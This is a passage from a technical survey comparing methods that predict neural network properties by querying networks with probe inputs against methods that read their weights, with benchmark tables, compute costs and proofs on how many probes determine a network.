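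Once training is over, analysing a new network takes k forward passes and no gradients. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (2024) argues that this typically takes less computing power than passing all the weights through a metanetwork. Training takes more, because it needs gradients through several target networks at once. Kahana and colleagues concede that it takes about as much computing power as training such networks, and that models the size of the image generator Stable Diffusion would need another solution.

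### Learned probes against random ones

Vanilla probing did about as well as the weight-reading methods of the time. Kahana and colleagues then tested whether this performance depended on learning the probes. They replaced the learned probes with unoptimised inputs and trained only C. They used random coordinates for the INRs and Dead Leaves images for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. Dead Leaves images are computer-generated pictures of overlapping shapes that look nothing like photographs.

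The random probes did as well as the learned ones overall, and clearly better on the Fashion-MNIST INRs. With 128 probes, random coordinates gave an accuracy of 0.856, compared with 0.808 for coordinates learned by gradient training. Even 64 random coordinates (0.832) beat 128 learned ones.

Kahana and colleagues suspect that the probes overfit, meaning that they fit peculiarities of the training networks that do not recur in new ones. The learned images show fine, noise-like patterns similar to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to push a network towards a particular output. Such patterns can trigger very specific responses. The probes also have many adjustable values with which to overfit. A 32 × 32 image has at least 1,024, so 128 probes have more than 130,000.

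That count can't explain the result on the INRs, where each probe is just two coordinates and 128 probes have only 256 adjustable values. Kahana and colleagues also observed that many of the learned coordinates lay far outside the picture, while the random ones always lay inside it, which fits the result better. Training fixes an INR's output only at the positions of real pixels. Its values elsewhere are a by-product of its starting weights and the course of its training, so a classifier that relies on them will do badly on new networks.

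### ProbeGen

Since the probes were the weak point, Kahana and colleagues changed how training produces them. In their method, Deep Linear Probe Generators or ProbeGen, no probe is adjusted directly. Each one has a code zᵢ, a list of 32 numbers, and a generator G shared by all probes turns the code into an input:

pᵢ = G(zᵢ)

As in vanilla probing, the target network runs on each pᵢ and C makes a prediction from the responses. The gradient then passes back through the target network and G to the codes. Because G generates every probe, a change to G from one probe also changes the others, so they can share useful patterns. After training, the probes are fixed inputs and the generator is no longer needed.

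For images, G is a stack of convolutional layers that starts from a very small grid and doubles its height and width at each layer. Neighbouring pixels therefore come from the same coarser values, which gives the probes some of the local structure of natural images without requiring knowledge of the target networks' training images. For INRs, G has two fully connected layers.

The unusual choice is to leave out the activation functions between the layers. Without them, a stack of layers is just a product of matrices, G₃G₂G₁z, which a single matrix could replace. The additional layers therefore do not let G produce anything new, but they do change what training finds. Suppose a single weight w is the product of two trained weights a and b. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w by about

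−η · L′(w) · (a² + b²)

With a = b = 0.1 the last factor is 0.02, and with a = b = 1 it is 2. The stronger pattern therefore changes a hundred times faster than the weaker one under the same gradient, so training tends towards a few strong patterns instead of many weak ones. Kahana and colleagues cite work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on this effect, which limits overfitting even though the training objective has no term for it.

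The codes also restrict image probes when there are many of them. A linear generator makes every probe by mixing the same 32 patterns and adding a constant, so 128 image probes cannot all vary independently. This doesn't limit the probes for INRs, which are only pairs of coordinates, because 32 numbers can produce any pair. ProbeGen still raised accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST INRs from 0.808 to 0.877, so the improvement there must come from how training moves the probes.

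The table gives accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST INRs and Kendall's τ on CNN Wild Park, each averaged over five runs.

| Number of probes | Fashion-MNIST, learned directly | Fashion-MNIST, ProbeGen | Wild Park, learned directly | Wild Park, ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.882 | 0.926 |
| 32 | 0.764 | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| 64 | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.933 |
| 128 | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

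On Wild Park, 16 generated probes did better than 128 directly learned ones (0.926 against 0.889), and adding more generated probes hardly helped. On Fashion-MNIST every doubling helped, which makes sense because each probe reveals one more point of an image. Random coordinates did better there than directly learned probes, and ProbeGen beat random coordinates by 0.877 to 0.856 with 128 probes. About two thirds of ProbeGen's gain over directly learned probes therefore only makes up for how much worse those probes did than random coordinates.

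Kahana and colleagues tested the effect of each part of the method separately. Putting activations back between the layers widened the gap between training and test performance and lowered the test scores. Removing the generator widened the gap further. Replacing the convolutions with fully connected layers also lowered performance on images, and the resulting probes showed little structure even with five layers. This last comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the convolutions, because a fully connected generator of the same dimensions overfitted so badly that the researchers had to use a narrower one.

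### What the responses reveal

The responses are easy to inspect, unlike a metanetwork's internal features. For the MNIST INRs, ProbeGen's coordinates cluster around the middle of the picture, where the digit is. Plotting the responses at those coordinates produces a partial image, and a person can recognise the digit from fewer than 20% of the pixels.

For the classifiers on Wild Park, each response is a list of ten class probabilities. Kahana and colleagues noticed that accurate networks put most of the probability on one class, even for these meaningless images, while poor networks spread it evenly. To test how much this difference matters, they reduced each response to its entropy, a single number that measures how evenly the probability is spread. A classifier that received only these numbers reached a τ of 0.877, not far below the full method's 0.932.

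So a large part of ProbeGen's success at predicting accuracy on Wild Park may come from measuring confidence. This works as long as confidence and accuracy are correlated, as they evidently are in this zoo. A network that was confident but inaccurate, for example because it had memorised its training data, could well get too high a score.

Faccio and colleagues also learned something from the probes themselves. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 84 components of every probing state shrank to almost exactly zero during training. These components were supposed to hold contact forces, but a bug in that version of the simulator set them all to zero, so they carried no information about any policy.

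### Choosing each query in light of earlier answers

All the methods so far give every network the same probes. Herrmann and colleagues built a version of input-probing, called interactive probing, that chooses each new probe based on the network's responses to earlier ones. They tested it on the recurrent-network zoos described in the first section.

At each step of the fixed version, a small network turns a learned vector into an input for the target LSTM. A second small network compresses the target's output, and a separate LSTM, the reader, adds the result to its memory of the earlier outputs. After the last step, a predictor uses the reader's output as its description of the target. In the interactive version, the network that creates the inputs receives the reader's latest output instead of a learned vector, so each input can depend on all of the target's earlier outputs. The two versions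 are otherwise the same.

The zoo of artificial languages shows why this can matter. Take the language from the first section, whose strings have one more b, one fewer c and two more d's than a's. Suppose the probe starts with "aaaab". From then on only one letter is allowed at each point, and a well-trained target predicts it. An interactive prober can feed the predicted letter back in and repeat until the string ends, at

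aaaabbbbbcccdddddd

Comparing the five b's, three c's and six d's with the four a's identifies the language. A fixed prober has to write its strings in advance, so it can find out how many d's the language requires only if one of those strings happens to have the right numbers of b's and c's. Trying all combinations quickly becomes impractical. Herrmann and colleagues prove that for some families of functions the interactive approach needs exponentially fewer queries.

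The trained system found this strategy by itself. Herrmann and colleagues looked at the inputs it sent to one LSTM and found strings from that LSTM's language when the probes had at least 12 letters. With only seven letters, the system learned nothing useful.

The descriptions were trained by emulation: another network receives the description and has to imitate the target's behaviour, and the training error measures how much the two differ. On the languages, the average error was 0.015 for interactive probing and 0.023 for fixed probing. On the LSTMs that classify rotated digits, both had an error of 0.017, presumably because much the same inputs are useful for every such network, so adapting them helps little.

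The interactive version's average advantage on the languages is less certain than it looks, because training was unstable. Over 15 runs from different random starts, the 95% interval for the error was 0.008 to 0.022 for the interactive version and 0.019 to 0.029 for the fixed version, so the two overlap. The best runs solved the task almost perfectly with a single probing sequence, while others failed. Running more sequences in parallel made training more reliable, but making them longer than necessary did not help and sometimes made training less stable.

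Interactive probing also did poorly on the rotated digits when Herrmann and colleagues trained it directly on the labels, without the emulation stage. Fixed probing did best in that setting. Herrmann and colleagues argue that one label per network gives too little feedback to learn how to choose inputs, whereas imitating a network's full behaviour gives a great deal. If they are right, interactive probing needs recorded behaviour as well as labels, but researchers have mostly used the other standard zoos with labels alone.

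### Models behind an interface

Companies often offer their strongest models only through an API that accepts inputs and returns outputs, which makes weight-reading impossible. Kahana and colleagues note that a trained input-prober needs no change, because someone can send the stored probes through the API and give the responses to C. Learning the probes still takes gradients, so the training networks have to be open even if the target is not. For target networks that do not allow gradients, Herrmann and colleagues suggest policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning, which estimate by trial and error how to change the probes.

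Most work on language models avoids the problem by using questions in ordinary language. For example, *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes LLMmap, an input-probing method whose probes are fixed in advance. It identifies a model by training a classifier on the model's responses to knowledge questions, safety-related requests and prompts that mix languages.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, examined how much the choice of questions matters. They set up three audits in which the answer was known:

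| What the auditor wants to know | Models | Questions aimed at the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fine-tuning data include politics? | 100 fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model | Questions about politics and government |
| Does a hidden instruction favour "natural" remedies and methods? | 100 configurations of Mistral Small | Neutral requests for recommendations |
| Can the system retrieve restricted company documents? | 120 configurations of Ministral 8B | Questions about finance and staff |

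The researchers sent the same questions to every model and used a standard text-embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers. They then measured the distance between each pair of models' answers, represented each model as a point in a low-dimensional space that preserves these distances, and trained an ordinary classifier on the points.

Questions aimed at the difference worked much better than unrelated ones, but even unrelated ones beat guessing in all three audits. An auditor may not know which questions are relevant, so Helm and colleagues also tried to find them automatically. They measured how much each pair of labelled models differed in their answers to each question, then used a matrix decomposition to weight each question by its contribution to the main pattern of differences. In the document audit, ten questions chosen this way brought the error close to zero,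 while about 20 of the rejected questions left it above 10%. The automatic choice agreed only loosely with the intended split between relevant and unrelated questions (0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and questions chosen by hand worked even better.

These audits depend on a labelled collection of similar models. In simulations, Helm and colleagues found that asking more questions could not make up for having too few labelled models. In all three audits, the labelled models and the model under test were variants of the same base model. An outside auditor of a commercial system would have to build such variants, but might not have access to the base model.

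Querying language models is harder because their answers to the same input usually vary, so estimating the distribution of answers takes repeated queries. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) notes that the cost rises steeply with the number of responses. Helm and colleagues avoided this cost by setting the models to always choose the most likely next word, but not every interface offers this setting.

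Querying can also predict performance on individual tasks. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) introduces QueRE, which asks a model follow-up questions and uses its replies to predict how well it is doing. On a hallucination test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, QueRE scored 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a method that reads the model's internal representations scored 0.60. On hate-speech detection with the same model, the internal method did better, scoring 0.98 to QueRE's 0.87.

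*AdaptPrint* (2026) applies adaptive questioning to commercial systems too. It presents a way to identify the model behind a language-model service by adapting the questions to the service's responses. A language model writes the opening question, under instructions to make it sound like a real user's request, with three to five concrete details and no obvious best answer. The instructions rule out questions that look like a fingerprinting test, and questions that most assistants would answer the same way, since those would not distinguish one model from another.

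## Which approach predicts better on the same benchmarks

On the four most widely used benchmarks, methods that run the target network now predict better than methods that only read its weights. The table below gives accuracy for the two INR sets and Kendall's τ for the two sets of image classifiers. The scores for ScaleGMN and HiddenProbe come from Sarangi and colleagues, and the rest come from Kahana and colleagues. HiddenProbe, which Sarangi and colleagues introduced in September 2026, queries the target with inputs and records the values of its hidden neurons as well as its outputs. Neural Graphs is the graph metanetwork of Kofinas and colleagues. Every method that queries the target uses 128 probes.

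| Method | What it uses | MNIST INRs | Fashion-MNIST INRs | CIFAR10-GS | CNN Wild Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | Weight statistics | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs, no probes | Weights | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| ScaleGMN | Weights | 0.966 | 0.808 | 0.941 | – |
| Neural Graphs, 128 probes | Weights and responses | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Vanilla probing | Outputs | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |
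| ProbeGen | Outputs | 0.984 | 0.877 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| HiddenProbe | Outputs and hidden activations | 0.986 | 0.886 | 0.965 | 0.940 |

Querying's lead varies a lot between benchmarks. On CIFAR10-GS, even StatNN misorders only 4.3% of pairs, and HiddenProbe reduces that to 1.8%. On Wild Park, where the architectures differ, Neural Graphs without probes misorders about 9% of pairs and ProbeGen 3.4%. On the Fashion-MNIST INRs, ProbeGen makes about a third fewer errors than ScaleGMN, the best weight-reading method in the table.

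HiddenProbe's lead over ProbeGen is less certain. The lead is several times the standard error of the difference on CIFAR10-GS, but less than twice the standard error on both INR sets and Wild Park, where chance could explain it.

Adding probe responses to Neural Graphs raises its τ on Wild Park from 0.817 to 0.885, which is no better than vanilla probing achieves without the weights. On the Fashion-MNIST INRs, Neural Graphs with probes scores 0.745, below vanilla probing's 0.808, even though it has the weights in addition to everything vanilla probing has. The likely reason is overfitting, since a predictor with more inputs has more ways to fit peculiarities of the training networks.

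Weight-readers have since scored higher on Wild Park. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) introduces the DNG-Encoder, a metanetwork whose graph follows the flow of information through the target network during a forward pass. Sarangi and colleagues list it at 0.874, compared with 0.817 for Neural Graphs without probes. This closes most of the gap to vanilla probing, but the DNG-Encoder still scores well below ProbeGen.

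### Where weight-readers match or beat input-probers

On the MNIST INRs, vanilla probing outperforms Neural Graphs without probes only if it uses enough probes. It scores 0.873 with 64 probes and 0.955 with 128, compared with 0.923 for Neural Graphs. ProbeGen scores 0.980 with 64 probes.

A more important exception comes from a harder set of INRs, which store the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. One version of the set has a single INR for each training image. The other, as *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding* describes it, adds ten more INRs for each of the 45,000 training images, each starting from different random weights. The validation and test images still have one INR each. The table shows the accuracies that Sarangi and colleagues list for the two versions.

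| Method | One INR per training image | With additional INRs |
|---|---|---|
| DWSNets | 0.345 | 0.413 |
| Zhou and colleagues' networks | 0.334 | 0.466 |
| Neural Graphs, no probes | 0.360 | 0.457 |
| ScaleGMN | 0.388 | 0.570 |
| Neural functional transformer | – | 0.634 |
| ProbeGen | 0.570 | 0.563 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.580 | 0.606 |

The additional INRs improve the score of every weight-reader for which both scores exist, by 7 to 18 percentage points, but they don't improve ProbeGen's score. This is expected because two INRs of the same picture can have very different weights, beyond the order of the neurons, and a weight-reader has to learn from examples which differences to ignore. The two INRs give nearly the same outputs at the pixel positions, so the second adds almost no new information for ProbeGen. HiddenProbe gains a little, perhaps because the hidden activations it uses do differ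 between INRs of the same picture.

With enough copies, the best weight-reader wins. The neural functional transformer (NFT) reaches 0.634, ahead of HiddenProbe at 0.606 and ProbeGen at 0.563. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) describes how the researchers trained it in two stages. In the first, an encoder reads the INR's weights θ and outputs an array of vectors, one for each patch of the picture. A decoder turns each vector into the weights θ̂ᵢ of a new INR for patch i. Training minimises the squared difference between the new INRs and the original over all pixel positions x:

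L = Σᵢ Σₓ (f(x; θ̂ᵢ) − f(x; θ))²

In the second stage, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained an ordinary transformer to predict the picture's class from the vectors.

Calculating this loss means running the target network at every pixel, so the NFT learns from the target's responses during training and only afterwards works from the weights alone. The result is still a success for weight-reading, but it depends on access to the behaviour of many training networks. It also depends on the encoder's attention layers. With the same two-stage training, an encoder made of linear equivariant layers reached only 45.4% on CIFAR-10. The NFT reached 98.5% on MNIST but only 79.3% on Fashion-MNIST, even though both training sets also had additional INRs. ProbeGen reached 87.7% on Fashion-MNIST with one INR per image.

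If random starting weights make INRs hard to read, controlling those weights should help. *End-to-End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification* (2025) tests this by making the fitting of the INRs part of the classifier's training. Training backpropagates the classifier's error through the steps that fit each INR, and adjusts the INRs' starting weights and learning rates. A standard transformer without any built-in symmetry then reads the fitted weights. It reaches 98.8% on MNIST, 90.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than HiddenProbe gets on ordinary INRs (98.6%, 88.6% and 58.0%). The method requires control over the training of the target networks, so it can't be used on an undocumented model from a public repository.

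*Ensuring Semantics in Weights of Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) summarises an INR in 20 numbers and gives them to a small classifier. On INRs with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this method scored 97.1% on MNIST and 76.5% on Fashion-MNIST, while DWSNets scored 85.7% and 67.1%. It comes close to ProbeGen on MNIST but is about 11 points behind on Fashion-MNIST.

Among small image classifiers, the clearest exception is SVHN-GS, a zoo of networks that recognise grayscale photographs of house numbers. Sarangi and colleagues list the hidden-neuron version of Zhou and colleagues' networks at 0.931 and ProbeGen at 0.873. The 0.931 is surprisingly high, since the closely related version that treats all neurons as interchangeable scores 0.856 and the other equivariant weight-readers on the list score between 0.858 and 0.872. *Neural Functional Transformers* also lists 0.931, with an uncertainty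 based on only two runs. An independent rerun is needed to settle which of the two methods scores higher. HiddenProbe scores higher than both, at 0.957.

### Small transformers

Output-only probing also trails on the two transformer zoos. Its competitor there is Transformer-NFN, the transformer metanetwork from 2024, which Tran and colleagues later extended with quasi-equivariant layers. Sarangi and colleagues report τ for each full zoo and for the networks that remain after removing those with less than 80% accuracy:

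| Method | MNIST, all | MNIST, 80% or more | AGNews, all | AGNews, 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.881 | 0.856 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| Flattened weights | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.879 | 0.862 |
| Transformer-NFN | 0.905 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Quasi-equivariant version | 0.911 | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.896 |
| ProbeGen | 0.898 | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.855 |
| HiddenProbe | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.901 |

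On the full MNIST zoo, ProbeGen is 0.007 behind Transformer-NFN. Among the accurate networks, the gap grows to 0.037, and ProbeGen also scores below StatNN and a plain network that reads the flattened weights. On AGNews, ProbeGen is behind Transformer-NFN by 0.025 on the full zoo and by 0.035 among the accurate networks. Choosing between good networks is usually the more useful task, so the gaps among accurate networks matter more than those on the full zoos.

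HiddenProbe has the best score in every column, with the same number of probes as ProbeGen (256) and about as many trained parameters as Transformer-NFN (1.8 million). The hidden activations evidently contain information about accuracy that the outputs for these probes lack. HiddenProbe's lead over the quasi-equivariant weight-reader is small, though. On the full AGNews zoo, HiddenProbe scores 0.916 and the weight-reader 0.914, which means HiddenProbe ranks one more pair of networks in a thousand correctly.

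### An earlier comparison on recurrent networks

Herrmann and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2024 on their two zoos of LSTMs, and the results depended on the property being predicted. They tested six encoders, each of which compresses an LSTM into 16 numbers. Four read the LSTM's weights, and two run it on probing sequences. The encoders had 1.2 to 2 million parameters, and the researchers trained each with 15 random seeds.

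Herrmann and colleagues first trained the encoders by emulation, the imitation task from the previous section. The table gives the average error on new LSTMs. The parameter transformer in the third row treats the weights of each neuron as one item in a sequence. Its output depends on the order of the neurons, as does the output of the flattened-weights encoder, so they trained both on copies of the LSTMs with the neurons shuffled.

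| Encoder | Artificial languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Parameter transformer | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet, adapted to LSTMs | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probing | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Interactive probing | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On both zoos, the two methods that query networks with inputs did better than every method that reads weights. The test suits them because it measures how well a method describes behaviour, which is what they observe. It also has a loophole, which appeared on the digits. The parameter transformer's 16 numbers contained little useful information, but the network meant to imitate each LSTM still classified the digits accurately, even when the LSTM itself classified them poorly. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the imitating network had simply learned to recognise digits at any rotation.

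In the second stage, the researchers trained a small predictor to infer properties of the LSTMs from the 16 numbers. For comparison, they also trained each encoder from scratch together with its predictor. They tested both on LSTMs whose languages or rotation angles were not in the encoders' earlier training data, although the predictor's training data included half of these LSTMs. For the language LSTMs, the properties were the language and the LSTM's accuracy. For the digit LSTMs, they were the rotation angle, the accuracy, the generalisation gap (how much worse the network does on new data than on its training data) and the training step (which of nine points in training the snapshot came from).

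Probing with inputs was better than reading weights at identifying what an LSTM had learned. Interactive probing with emulation training was clearly best at identifying the language, and both kinds of probing were better at identifying the rotation angle. Interactive probing also generally did best at predicting accuracy on the languages, but DWSNet performed most consistently on the other three properties of the digit classifiers. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results overall do not clearly favour any one encoder.

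One reason may be that predicting these properties requires less knowledge of the network's behaviour. Across all encoders and seeds, the emulation error correlated at 0.99 with the error in identifying the language, but only at about 0.5 with the error in predicting accuracy on the same zoo. The training step may also be clearer from the weights than from the behaviour. The last two snapshots come from steps 10,000 and 20,000, and an LSTM could behave much the same at both while its weights keep changing.

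This study uses more random seeds than the later work on image classifiers, but far fewer target networks. Its methods are also out of date, both for reading weights and for querying with inputs, since its strongest weight-reader is an early design and it predates ProbeGen.

### Querying an INR reads the picture

Input-probing has its largest leads on the INRs because each response of an INR is one pixel of the stored picture. ProbeGen's 128 probes can sample at most 16% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit and 12.5% of the 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and its classifier has to recognise the picture from this sample. A weight-reader has to work out what the picture looks like from θ before it can recognise it.

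Even the choice of pixels matters less than one might expect. On Fashion-MNIST, a small classifier that uses 128 random pixels, about a sixth of the picture, reaches an accuracy of 0.856, compared with 0.808 for ScaleGMN, one of the strongest metanetworks.

The obvious baseline is to run the INR at every pixel position and give the resulting image to an ordinary image classifier. The comparisons by Kahana and colleagues and by Sarangi and colleagues omit this baseline, but *Signal Processing for Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) includes it, using a convolutional network with only two layers. This network reached 87.6% accuracy on MNIST and 59.5% on CIFAR-10. A network of similar capacity that worked directly on the INR, without producing an image, reached 88.1% and 62.5%. A plain network that read the flattened weights reached about 10% on both, no better than guessing.

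The INRs in these experiments come from different sources, so small differences between papers mean little. But a two-layer network given all the pixels does about as well on CIFAR-10 as HiddenProbe with 128 probes (58.0%). On MNIST the two-layer network does much worse than ProbeGen, which uses far fewer pixels, so the network's small size must be limiting it. A full-sized image classifier should do better on both datasets. That would fit Kofinas and colleagues' remark that methods for INRs have not caught up with networks applied to the original images.

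The INR results are therefore good evidence that current metanetworks have trouble working out a network's function from its weights, even though in theory they can represent the solution. The results are weak evidence for input-probing in general, because the outputs for a small fraction of the possible inputs are enough to reveal the label in this task, and many other properties of a network are harder to detect.

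### Confidence explains much of the lead on Wild Park

The scores for predicted accuracy also have a simple explanation, at least in part. The entropy-only classifier of Kahana and colleagues, from the previous section, received a single number for each response:

H = −Σ p ln p

If a network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each, the entropy of its output is about 0.50. If it gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1, the entropy is about 2.30, the maximum. On Wild Park, these entropies alone, one per probe, gave a τ of 0.877. That is slightly better than the DNG-Encoder (0.874) and clearly better than Neural Graphs without probes (0.817), two metanetworks that predict from the weights.

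Entropy alone orders about 94% of pairs of models correctly, compared with 96.6% for the full version of ProbeGen. Confidence therefore accounts for most of ProbeGen's accuracy, but the other information in the outputs reduces the errors by almost half.

The zoo's composition probably makes confidence a better predictor of accuracy. Its snapshots come from different points in each network's training, and classifiers tend to become both more accurate and more confident as they train. Many pairs in the test set will therefore contain snapshots from different stages of training, which a measure of confidence can tell apart. Confidence would be less useful for comparing fully trained models.

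This could also explain the results on transformers. If output-only probing relies mainly on confidence, it should do worse when all the networks are accurate and most are confident. ProbeGen's scores do fall more than those of most other methods when the poor networks are removed. But this is only a guess, and confirming it would require running the same entropy test on the transformer zoos.

### How comparable the scores are

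Few of these numbers come from an experiment in which one team ran every method. Sarangi and colleagues say they copied their baseline figures for the INRs and CNNs from the original papers, so those methods had whatever tuning their developers gave them. They ran ProbeGen themselves only on test beds where nobody had tried it. There they tuned ProbeGen and HiddenProbe the same way, testing 27 combinations of learning-rate settings on the validation data.

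Copying a score from another paper can change which method ranks higher. *Neural Functional Transformers* compares MNIST scores of 92.9% for Zhou and colleagues' networks and 85.7% for DWSNets. But the 85.7% matches the score that Navon and colleagues reported for a set with one INR per image, while the 92.9% comes from a set with additional INRs. Sarangi and colleagues list scores for both methods with one INR per image, and there DWSNets score higher, at 85.7% against 79.1% for Zhou and colleagues' networks.

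Sarangi and colleagues describe the reported uncertainties as standard errors over five seeds, but the NFT figures come from two or three runs. There are also small inconsistencies, such as ProbeGen's score on the full AGNews zoo, which is 0.885 in one place and 0.882 in another. More importantly, a new seed changes the predictor's training but not the zoo, so the uncertainties don't show how much the scores would change with another collection of target networks.

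The main result still holds on the INRs and Wild Park, where ProbeGen leads the methods that only read weights by much more than these errors. Leads of less than about 0.01, however, are too small to justify preferring one method over another. ProbeGen's size does not explain its lead. On the INRs, ProbeGen and HiddenProbe each have about 0.4 million trained parameters, compared with 1.1 to 1.7 million for the two versions of ScaleGMN and 15 to 22 million for Zhou and colleagues' networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

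The networks in these comparisons are also tiny. A metanetwork can process all their weights, so size alone does not explain why the methods that read weights do worse here. These results don't show whether either approach stays as accurate on networks a thousand or a million times larger.

### How much computation each approach takes

Kahana and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that ProbeGen and Neural Graphs need to process a batch of 64 target networks, with 128 probes for each method:

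| Method | MNIST INRs | CIFAR10-GS |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Graphs | 63.40 billion | 94.56 billion |
| ProbeGen | 0.02 billion | 3.41 billion |

A rough calculation confirms the scale of the smallest figure. An INR has 1,120 weights, excluding biases, and each takes one multiplication and one addition per query. Sending 128 queries to each of 64 networks therefore takes 1,120 × 2 × 128 × 64, or about 18 million, operations. Kahana and colleagues put the reduction in computation at 30 to 1,000 times, but the rounded figures for the INRs suggest an even larger reduction for those networks.

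This comparison has only one competitor, Neural Graphs, which requires a lot of computation. It applies a transformer to a graph with a node for every neuron, and in this test it also processed the responses to 128 probes. StatNN needs only a few statistics per layer and a simple regression model. Other metanetworks require an amount of computation between these two.

Operation counts are also a poor guide to running time for networks this small. Sarangi and colleagues measured how long several methods take to go through the 55,000 INRs in the MNIST training set. ProbeGen took 109 seconds, HiddenProbe 156, the NFT 165 and DWSNets 175. Zhou and colleagues' networks were faster than ProbeGen, at 91 seconds, and even a plain network that reads flattened weights took 103. The times differ by less than a factor of two, probably because all the methods spend much of their time on the same work,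 such as loading the data. The test did not include Neural Graphs, so there is no measured time saving to compare with its thousandfold saving in operations.

ProbeGen's advantage in operation count depends heavily on the type of target network. The CIFAR10-GS classifiers have about four times as many weights as the INRs, but ProbeGen needs more than a hundred times as many operations for them. Convolutions reuse their weights across the image, so running the network takes many more operations than it has weights. Neural Graphs needs only about 50% more operations for the classifiers than for the INRs, and ProbeGen's advantage falls to a factor of 28. Larger images would increase the number of operations per query, whereas the number needed to read a convolutional network's weights does not depend on image size.

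## How many queries determine a network

ProbeGen succeeded with 128 queries, but some other property might depend on how a network behaves on inputs between the probes, so this success doesn't show whether responses can replace the weights in general. In September 2026, Sarangi and colleagues proved that a finite number of responses is enough for networks with smooth activations, but not for ReLU networks.

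### Networks with smooth activations

The theorem covers networks that are analytic in both their inputs and their parameters. A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. The activations tanh, sigmoid, SiLU and sine are analytic, and so are networks built from them. ReLU is not analytic because it has a corner at zero.

Let q be the number of weights and biases. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 probes, two networks f(·; θ₁) and f(·; θ₂) of the same design satisfy

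f(pⱼ; θ₁) = f(pⱼ; θ₂) for j = 1, …, 2q + 1

only if they compute the same function on all inputs. "Almost any" means that the exceptions have zero volume, so probes drawn at random from a continuous distribution work with probability 1. The same probes also work for every pair of networks at once, so nobody has to adapt them to the target.

A similar fact about polynomials makes this plausible. Two points determine a straight line, and n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree n, because the difference between two such polynomials can be zero at no more than n points unless it is zero everywhere. The theorem requires about twice as many responses as the one per coefficient that a polynomial needs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

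The one-parameter function f(x; θ) = sin(θx) shows where the doubling comes from. With only the probe x = 1, every θ gives the same response as π − θ, so the probe can't identify θ. Adding the probe x = √2 distinguishes all values of θ except for some isolated pairs, one of which appears in the table. A third probe, x = √3, separates those pairs too.

| Probe | Response of θ ≈ 0.191 | Response of θ ≈ 6.474 |
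|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| √2 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| √3 | 0.324 | −0.976 |

The general argument is similar. A pair of parameter settings consists of 2q numbers, so the pairs that compute different functions occupy at most 2q dimensions. Each random probe separates all the remaining pairs except a set with at least one dimension fewer. After 2q probes, only isolated pairs can remain, and one more probe separates those. The rigorous proof uses the Finite Witness Theorem, which Tal Amir and colleagues published in 2023.

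The bound is nearly the lowest possible. For networks with one hidden layer and sine activations, Sarangi and colleagues constructed a whole region of probe sets, each of which has 2q − 2 probes and fails to separate some pair of different functions. A guarantee for almost all probe sets therefore needs at least 2q − 1 probes, although fewer might be enough if they are specially chosen.

The standard INRs have widths 2, 32, 32 and 1, so they have 96 + 1,056 + 33 = 1,185 parameters. Their sine activations are analytic, so 2,371 probes determine the whole function. That is three times the number of pixels in an MNIST image, because the theorem also covers the function's values between the pixels and outside the image. The CIFAR10-GS classifiers have 4,970 weights and would need 9,941 probes if their activations were all smooth.

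In practice, ProbeGen and HiddenProbe use 128 probes on both benchmarks. For the INRs, this is about 5% of the number sufficient to reconstruct the function, and with it every function-level property. This is consistent with the theorem because predicting the digit class requires only a small part of that information.

### From telling networks apart to predicting their properties

If different functions always give different responses, the responses identify the function and therefore determine every property of that function. To show that an ordinary neural network can learn to predict such a property from the responses, Sarangi and colleagues also had to prove that the property varies continuously with them.

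They do this by restricting the weights to a closed and bounded set. Suppose the responses of a sequence of networks converge to those of a network f. Because the weights are bounded, the weights of some subsequence converge to a limit θ*. The network with weights θ* gives the same responses as f, so it computes the same function. Networks with nearly the same responses therefore compute nearly the same function, and a continuous property has nearly the same value for both. The classical universal approximation theorem then guarantees that a network can predict the property from the responses to any desired precision.

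This gives input-probing the same kind of guarantee that Dayan and colleagues proved for weight-reading metanetworks. The number of probes stays at 2q + 1 however precise the prediction has to be, and one set of probes works for every continuous function-level property. Only the classifier that processes the responses has to grow. The limitations of the weight-reading theorem also apply, including the lack of any bound on the number of training networks.

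### Why no finite set of probes works for ReLU networks

Suppose the probes are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and consider this network with three hidden neurons:

g(x) = ReLU(x − 0.55) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.65)

| x | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
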